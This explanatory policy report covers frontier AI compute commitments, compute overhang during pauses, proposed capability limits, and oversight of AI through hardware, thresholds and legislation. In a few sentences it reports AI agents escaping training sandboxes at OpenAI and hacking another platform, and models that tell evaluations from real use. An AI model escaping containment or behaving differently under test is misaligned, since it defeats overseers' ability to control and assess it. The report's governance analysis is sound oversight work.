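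When construction slows, a developer can keep its training runs growing for a while by moving chips from other work to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that final training runs take a tenth of a developer's compute. From that starting point, if total compute grows 2.2-fold a year and training runs grow fivefold, training will take up about half of the total after two years and all of it before the end of the third. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that developers could keep shifting chips to training for another year or two. Those chips have to come from experiments or from serving customers, so a larger model now means fewer new algorithms or less revenue later.

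## Does a build-out of this size make AI development harder to slow?

Frontier developers have promised to buy far more compute than their current revenue could pay for. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion and OpenAI's about $750 billion, according to Michael Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026). In late November 2026, their annualized revenue was about $81 billion and $70 billion respectively, so each has committed roughly eleven times its current annual revenue.

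The lock-in argument is that promises like these will keep AI development going even if it becomes dangerous. Developers owe fixed payments, often under take-or-pay contracts, so they release models quickly and train more capable ones to bring in revenue. Lenders, chip makers and regions come to depend on the spending and use their influence to protect it. Herrera describes a similar loop, in which expected productivity attracts more finance, and warns that governments may respond only after the direction is locked in.

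### Momentum and the dilemma of control

The historian Thomas Hughes called this kind of effect "technological momentum". In a 1969 article, he traced how the German company BASF built huge high-pressure plants that supplied nitrates for explosives in the First World War. After the war, its engineers looked for other uses for their equipment and skills, and began making methanol, then gasoline from coal. By the early 1930s oil was cheap and the gasoline was losing money. The company, by then part of IG Farben, asked the state for help, and in December 1933 the Nazi government guaranteed a price and a market for the gasoline.

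Hughes's theory predicts that if demand for AI falls short, data center owners will look for new uses and public support before they shut anything down. Consistent with this, OpenAI's finance chief briefly raised the idea of a federal backstop in 2025. But an owner can keep its infrastructure and change what it sells, as BASF did when it changed its product twice while keeping its plants and expertise. Data center owners similarly need customers for their computing power, but may not care much whether those customers are training a more capable model or running an old one. Hughes also thought that strong outside pressure could redirect a mature system, as oil crises and regulation did to American carmakers in the 1970s.

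David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but changing it has become slow and expensive by the time the harm is clear. One of his examples was lead in gasoline, which refineries and engine makers had designed their products around.

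AI may be going through the same sequence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are capable enough to study, but the build-out took off in 2023, so a slowdown now would disrupt far more contracts than one then. Acting early is also risky, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who warn of an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work.

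Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply, such as those with short build times and low fixed costs. AI campuses have high fixed costs, but they are fairly quick to build, and most of the money goes into short-lived chips. A data center therefore needs new investment several times in its life, and each round is a chance to reconsider, whereas a nuclear plant involves one big decision every few decades.

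### Do fixed payments require better models?

Both companies need revenue to meet their commitments. Spread evenly over 15 years, Anthropic's commitments would cost about $60 billion a year, three-quarters of its current revenue. Over ten years, they would cost $90 billion a year, which exceeds its current revenue. The actual payments probably start lower and rise as new sites open, but both companies are clearly counting on growth.

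Tech Defused's *The AI Reckoning* reports that Amodei has said Anthropic buys only as much compute as it could afford in a "10th percentile scenario", meaning one worse than about nine in ten of the outcomes it considers plausible. The rule is sensible if the company can estimate the scenarios well. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026) reports that he told CNBC on November 19 that it is hard to predict how much compute Anthropic needs.

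The argument is weaker when it moves from needing revenue to needing better models. Existing models bring in revenue and can run on the chips used for research, which has taken up most of OpenAI's compute. If every developer stopped training frontier models at once, each could use its research chips to serve paying customers, and profits might rise for a while.

A developer that stopped alone could lose customers to a rival's newer model while its rent stayed the same. Fixed payments therefore discourage a company from slowing down alone much more than they discourage an agreement that covers its competitors. Even under an agreement, developers would have to fill the capacity they have ordered for later years. Existing models might attract enough new users to fill it, but nobody has tested that at anything like this scale.

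### Have the commitments changed any decisions?

The evidence here is circumstantial. According to a magazine feature reposted by Readwise, Anthropic was hurrying to keep up with competitors and closing a multibillion-dollar investment round in the days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. That made it an awkward time for its safety testers to ask for a delay. The feature shows that the pressure existed, but not that Anthropic released something it would otherwise have held back.

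In a January 2026 essay, quoted by Lockwood in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei wrote that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks". His testimony is useful because he makes such decisions, but he attributes the difficulty to competition. Developers would compete even if they owned no data centers and owed no rent. Debt may make the race worse, but that is an inference.

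In the clearest case of a decision to slow down, OpenAI went ahead despite hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". But the pause covered training and testing, so OpenAI could keep selling access to models it had already released. A longer pause would have been a harder test of whether such commitments make it difficult to slow down.

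Lobbying doesn't follow the size of the commitments either. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports criticism of OpenAI executives' role in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic has committed more money to compute than OpenAI, yet it wants governments to be able to block models that are too dangerous. Amodei renewed that argument on June 10, 2026, the day Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom announced the $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). Two companies are too few to rule out an effect of compute contracts on lobbying, but something else must explain much of the difference between them.

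Suppliers and lenders have a stake in the build-out. Nvidia, for example, has guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease in Ohio. Nvidia needs OpenAI to pay its rent and buy chips, but a limit on model capability might not threaten either. Liu (2026) reports in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* that chip industry sources expected demand to keep rising when Amodei called for slower progress in September. Chip makers may have little reason to oppose a slowdown that lets their customers keep buying.

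Regions are divided over the build-out. Losing data center revenue would badly hurt Loudoun County, Virginia. But the build-out has also created an organized opposition, as November's local votes showed.

### How the build-out could make slowing easier

Companies renegotiate these contracts more often than one would expect from the headline totals. Stargate's partners, for example, scaled back both their first phase and their expansion at Abilene. As long as compute is scarce, a developer that wants to slow down can probably find someone to take over part of its capacity.

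But the new user may well be a competitor. Anthropic, for example, now rents a site that its rival xAI built. Flexible contracts therefore make it cheaper for one company to slow down, but they do much less to slow the industry. If the whole industry slowed down, developers would struggle to find anyone to take over their leases.

Investors can also slow the build-out, because it depends on new borrowing. High yields have already led CoreWeave to rule out more unsecured debt for now. If lenders' caution halved the growth of compute, AI time horizons might grow 25% to 50% more slowly. But lenders respond to the risk of losing money, not to dangerous capabilities. They would probably turn away a weak neocloud long before a leading developer whose payments Broadcom or Nvidia had guaranteed.

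Financial pressure may even give developers a reason to slow down. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. A developer with huge bills might welcome an agreement that let it spend less on training without falling behind.

Large campuses also give governments something to regulate. A gigawatt site is visible in satellite images and takes years to replace, so a developer can't quietly move it to avoid a rule. Frontier training would be much harder to control if it needed only a few rented servers.

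### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is capacity that exists but is not being used to train the most capable models, and that developers could turn to that use quickly. It could make a pause in training less effective than it looks. Suppose the world's capacity doubles every seven months, and frontier training stops for 14 months while construction continues. Capacity doubles twice, so developers have four times as much when they resume:

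| Capacity, relative to the start of the pause | Start | After 14 months | After 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Training stops, construction continues | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Training and construction both stop for 14 months | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If only training stops during a 14-month pause, computing capacity keeps growing on schedule, and developers could quickly start a run four times as large as their last. If construction stops too, they resume with the chips they had, and capacity stays 14 months behind schedule. If construction slows so that capacity doubles every 14 months, they resume with twice the capacity. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of nine months per doubling, uninterrupted construction would leave them with about 2.9 times the capacity they had before the pause.

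Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that quadrupling training compute would lengthen a model's time horizon only about 1.9-fold if algorithms stayed the same. At the old pace, time horizons would have grown fourfold in 14 months, so a pause that stopped all progress in algorithms would have a lasting effect even if training compute quadrupled.

If researchers kept improving algorithms at the central estimate of 3.5-fold a year, the jump would be about 3.6-fold, which would make up almost all of the lost progress soon after training resumed. Research during a pause therefore matters about as much as construction.

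The overhang argument has several weaknesses. Investors pay for data centers partly because they expect better models, so a long pause in training would probably slow construction as well. Developers would be using the chips to serve customers during the pause, so moving them back to training would reduce revenue. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need large runs to learn which ideas work at scale.

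A government could also limit how fast developers resume. If it let the compute used in the largest training runs double only every seven months after the pause, those runs would stay 14 months behind, however many chips developers had. Enforcing this limit would be difficult because developers would have the means and a strong financial reason to move faster.

Even a pause followed by a jump gives researchers time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Whether this benefit outweighs the danger of a sudden jump depends on how much researchers can learn about safety from models weaker than those to come.

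Stopping construction as well as training would remove most of the overhang, but it would break many more commitments. Builders, utilities and lenders would lose business, and developers could not earn revenue by running existing models in unfinished data centers. Pausing only training would therefore cost the least, but it is also the pause that developers could undo fastest.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

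Amodei's September plan would have AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, first among democracies and later worldwide. It would not halt training. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other leading executives also saw a need for a coordinated slowdown, but that some tech leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety alone.

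On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

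Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, as Pachocki (2026) had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text once it has finished pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of two means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss.

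OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to large differences in ability, so the exact placement of a limit would be important.

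Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss alone. Each company tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, possibly "a more dangerous path".

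The best available estimate supports this objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov finds that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at their frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same applied to the leading private models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers at the limit would put more chips and effort into improvements the limit didn't cover.

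A fixed compute limit gets weaker every year because better algorithms let developers train the same model with less compute. A perplexity limit has the advantage that it would still apply to that model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Kaplan's reply would require anyone to stop buying chips. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could use its chips for customers, experiments or reinforcement learning while it acquired more. When the companies agreed to loosen the limit, the developer would have more chips ready for pretraining, so the limit would itself create a compute overhang.

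### The draft treaty and the lawsuit

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, drafted a much stricter international agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of what a recent frontier model used. Sixteen H100s running at full rated speed would take about a year to perform that many. Owners of larger groups of chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities, but could still run existing models there. The main weakness of a compute limit is that researchers may find ways to produce dangerous capabilities with less compute, so the agreement would also restrict research that could lead to this.

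The treaty would let owners earn money from chips they already have, but much of the planned construction would no longer be needed if nobody could train larger models. The treaty would also monitor the production of new chips, which matters because the agreement might have to last for years. If capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would be about 100 times as large after five years, and a country that left the treaty could start using its share at once. A long ban on training therefore needs limits on the chip stock, or a reliable way to disable chips, much more than a 14-month pause does.

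On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs are suing under a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. No court had ruled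 on the claims by November 13.

Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which could be an early obstacle. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case. Chips belonging to Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle could still train models for other developers, and the defendants would probably still owe rent on data centers they could no longer use for training.

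| Proposal | Chips already in use | Chips ordered or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan | Continue training and serving models, with outside evaluators | No limit in the three steps of the plan |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Continue, but cannot train a model past the agreed limit without enough safeguards | No limit proposed |
| Draft treaty | Move to monitored sites and run existing models, with only small training runs | Production monitored, with new chips going to monitored sites |
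| Lawsuit | Could run existing models, but the defendants could not develop or deploy new ones | No direct limit |
| Local and state moratoriums | Unaffected | Cannot go into large new sites in the places covered |

The two plans from AI company leaders do not restrict chip purchases, which is consistent with the lock-in argument because these leaders have hundreds of billions of dollars in bills to pay. But they would make the same choice if they thought chips do more good than harm under the right rules. A better test would be a developer reaching an agreed limit just as a large new campus opened, and having to decide whether to leave part of it idle.

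## Can AI be overseen through the computing capacity it runs on?

Any limit on AI development needs someone to check that developers keep to it. A developer can copy a model or an algorithm quickly and store it almost anywhere, but the chips that train a leading model fill a very large building. Many researchers have therefore proposed overseeing AI partly through its hardware.

The fullest case for this comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compare compute with the other things AI development needs, such as data, algorithms and skilled people, and argue that compute is the easiest to govern for four reasons:

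- It is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because chips and operations are easy to count.
- A few companies control its supply. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips.

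A government could use these properties to see who is developing powerful AI, to steer chips toward uses it favors, or to deny chips to a developer that breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues explain why rules on the use of finished models would not be enough. Running one copy takes few chips, and thieves can steal a model, so a government has a better chance of finding the training run than of finding every copy, which it may never do.

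Some of this has changed since 2024. An October 2023 executive order required companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Chip design has become less concentrated as Google, Amazon and Chinese companies supply more of their own chips. Five companies now own most of the chips, and this growing concentration of ownership makes it easier for a regulator to find out where they are.

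### What outsiders can see

Researchers can estimate the size of many data centers without any help from the owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff do it:

1. They find the site through news reports, permits or satellite images. An AI data center usually has large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.
2. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these into the amount of heat the site can remove.
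3. They convert the heat into power for computing equipment, since nearly all of that power ends up as heat.
4. They work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, and divide the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment.

Staff counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one Google building in Omaha, and the model used this count to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW of power for computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,200 watts per H100-equivalent.

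Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 1 GW is probably between 0.7 and 1.4 GW. The record for power at a single site takes about five months to grow by that factor. The estimates are good enough to tell who has the largest campuses, but too rough to enforce a limit to within 10%.

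Permits and company statements help catch mistakes in power estimates. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates that ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building and settled on 147 MW. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff at first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got an impossible 1.5 GW for one building.

Trackers can also disagree. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI found that New Carlisle was the first campus to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily find out why the two differ, because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies rather than publishing it, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

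On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW, but a site below that size can still be large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. Over 90 days, at 40% of the chips' rated speed, such a run needs about 16,000 H100s drawing about 23 MW. Satellite images can identify the companies with the most compute, but a developer could cross a legal threshold of 10^26 operations at a site that nobody is tracking.

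Satellites can also observe data centers in countries that do not cooperate. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A government could put a site underground, but Sastry and colleagues expect this to raise the cost significantly, and the site would still have to release its heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* similarly says that large chillers are hard to hide.

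### Who knows what the chips are doing?

Satellite images rarely reveal who uses a data center, and never what for. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative". Companies and officials involved with a site know more, though each usually knows only part of it:

| Who | What they usually know | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | The owner, the cost, the tenant and the rent | What the tenant runs |
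| Utilities | How much power the site draws, hour by hour | Which chips use the power, and for whom |
| Cloud providers | The chips, the paying customer and the hours of use | What the customer's jobs do, and what it rents elsewhere |
| Financial and energy regulators | Debts, permits and grid connections | Almost anything about the models |
| AI regulators | Safety plans and incidents that developers report | Which chips the developer used, and how many |

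Much of this separation is deliberate. Cloud customers want assurance that their provider, which may compete with them, is not looking at how they train their models. Utilities have no reason to ask, and each regulator collects only what its own laws require. A company like Google, which owns its chips and develops its own models, knows about both, but outsiders have to rely on what it tells them.

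Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, such as safety. (They would then cap the first share to slow development.)

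A regulator would learn far more from these disclosures than from a count of chips, since two companies with a million chips each could be using them very differently. The weak point is the labels, because an experiment that makes a model better at following instructions could count as either safety or capability research, and a company facing a cap would have an incentive to choose whichever label helped it stay under the cap.

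### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold as a trigger for examining a model more closely. Training compute can serve this purpose because it is a rough proxy for capability.

Developers can calculate it before they start. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data:

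operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An auditor could check this figure against the hardware time used. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours, which comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The two results differ by about 16%, while the main legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

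| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Size of developer | Any | Any, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
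| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold and below both American ones. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it does not. The EU also requires the most of developers, because they have to reduce the risks they find. California and New York mainly require a company to write down its own safety rules and follow them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such published safety frameworks. An Illinois law goes further than those two states by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois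 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The American threshold is close to what a recent frontier model needs, so a developer could avoid these duties by training a leading model with slightly less compute. The EU's lower threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers models that are relatively cheap to train. At 40% of rated speed and the March 2026 H100 price of $2.35 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $8 million, compared with about $80 million for 10^26.

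David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, raised this objection in October to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill had a 10^25 threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern is reasonable because many start-ups can raise $8 million. A revenue test would exempt them, but it could also exempt a well-funded company that trains a dangerous model before it has sold anything. California's mix of light duties for every developer above a compute threshold and heavier ones for large companies seems a reasonable compromise.

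### Why training compute predicts less than it did

Developers now make much of their progress after the first stage of training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a similar model given extra training in reasoning and more time to work on each question. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems, with little extra compute. Spending the same compute on more of the original training would have changed almost nothing. California and the EU count reinforcement learning toward their compute thresholds, but this hardly helps if such a small addition to the total can improve a model so much.

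Neither law counts the compute that a model uses when answering customers. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in this compute could derail governance based on training-compute thresholds. This growth would also make a stolen model less useful, because a thief would need many chips to get its best performance. Oversight would then depend less on finding the training run and more on knowing who rents large numbers of chips. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise finds that the assumptions behind training thresholds may be breaking down.

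Better algorithms also weaken the link. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a government would have to lower its compute threshold about tenfold every two years to keep covering models of the same ability.

Sacks would move the threshold in the other direction. The disagreement is about what a threshold is for. One meant to identify the leading companies should rise as they use more compute, while one meant to catch any model above a certain level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, so no single number can do both. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and its research center has published outside advice on this, including Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025).

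One substitute is to regulate developers by size. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the first version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, which combined a compute threshold with revenue and AI spending tests for larger developers. Spending is harder to reduce than the compute for one training run, and it also includes experiments and reinforcement learning.

Another substitute is to test what models can do, which is the closest measure of the actual risk. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Compute still has the advantage that a developer knows the amount before the model exists. It is probably most sensible to use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

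### Checks on cloud customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar "know your customer" system for cloud computing, in which providers would check the identity of anyone renting a large amount of compute and report very large jobs to a regulator. The regulator could also require developers to meet safety rules before they get access, such as having a model audited before renting the chips to run it on a large scale.

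In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty a year later, and no general requirement of this kind appears to be in force in December 2026. Some private and diplomatic agreements include checks, such as the agreement for the UAE's Abu Dhabi campus.

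Checks on compute customers would reveal most about mid-sized ones, since a little-known company could rent the roughly 1,600 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 operations. They would add little about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose compute contracts are already widely reported. However, a customer can divide its work among several providers or rent through another company, so somebody would have to combine the providers' reports. There is no direct evidence yet of how much such a system would detect.

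### Export licenses and chip location

Export licensing is the only control on AI hardware that a government already uses on a large scale. Since October 2022, US rules have required a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials judge each application by the buyer, the country and the chip. The rules have changed repeatedly. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing some sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Before that, it refused them by default.

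Licenses presumably explain part of the gap in AI compute between China and the United States, but American companies have also spent far more on data centers. Licenses also block harmless research, because officials can judge a buyer but cannot see what it will do with the chips. And licensing gives China a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

Smuggling reduces the effect by an unknown amount. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he was unaware of any diversion.

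Location verification is meant to make smuggling easier to spot. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says, but a chip that stops replying might be in another country, broken or switched off.

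Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could check where its chips were. Bills introduced in Congress that year, including the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips, but no such requirement appears to have become law. Nobody has published evidence of how location checks affect smuggling. Even if they worked perfectly, they would only help enforce export rules and would not show what the chips were computing.

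Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that could enforce rules themselves. A chip might need a digital license that a regulator renews, or a large training run might need approval from several parties, as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They call these ideas "highly speculative". A hacker who took control of the system could shut down data centers around the world, so these controls would make sense only if the danger from AI were extreme and the security very good.

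### Three bills in Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were pending in the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Stage | What sets it apart | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations do the checking, with no binding federal safety standards | Developers and their models |
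| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff on December 3 | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Mainly models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for some of the harm their models do | Models and developers, possibly including their compute |

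None of these bills regulates data centers directly. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow or restrict "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, but the limit would apply to developers, so cloud providers and landlords could keep building. A separate set of bills from Senator Mark Warner would cover both frontier models and the data centers that support them, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

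The bills also differ on who should do the checking. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom supports independent verification, argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" when the first FRONTIER Act came out, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He reasoned that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, which is true, but if developers could choose and pay their own verifiers, lenient ones might win the most business, as critics say happened with credit rating agencies before 2008. Government evaluators would avoid this conflict of interest, but the government would need to hire enough people who understand the models.

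The SAFE AI Act would set minimum requirements that states could add to, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. Neither of the other two bills would override stronger state laws. A federal draft from June had included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

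Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although emergency orders to stop a dangerous model would be available almost immediately. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. Only one Republican has backed the act so far, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. In the meantime, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

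### Privacy, state power and the wrong target

Oversight of compute can expose private information. Cloud records might reveal a company's trade secrets or a person's sensitive data, and a government database of chips and their uses would attract spies. Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small-scale computing and collecting as little detail as possible. The exemption is a fairly convincing safeguard, since no household would reach a threshold of 1,600 H100s. But if chips keep getting cheaper and the threshold stays the same, ordinary businesses will eventually cross it. Leaks are harder to prevent, though a regulator could reduce the damage by collecting totals instead of records of individual jobs.

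A government could also abuse its control over compute to punish critics or favor particular companies. Requiring several parties to approve a decision would make abuse harder, but it would also let any of them block useful work. The risk of abuse is a strong argument against a remote off switch, which would let officials act first and defend the decision later. It is a weak argument against a duty to report large training runs, because that gives officials some information but they would still have to go to court or use another legal power to stop a run.

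The third objection is that hardware is the wrong target, because the danger comes from what models do. When hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026, it was already well known that OpenAI had many chips, so a better chip registry would not have helped. Some specialized models, for example in biology, could also be dangerous while using far less compute than a chatbot.

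Sastry and colleagues accept that compute is only part of AI governance, but argue that records of compute help regulators decide which companies to inspect, and that inspectors can then look at the models. This approach works well for large developers, but not for small, specialized models that fall below every threshold. For those models, they suggest using the large computers that governments can oversee to build defenses against them.
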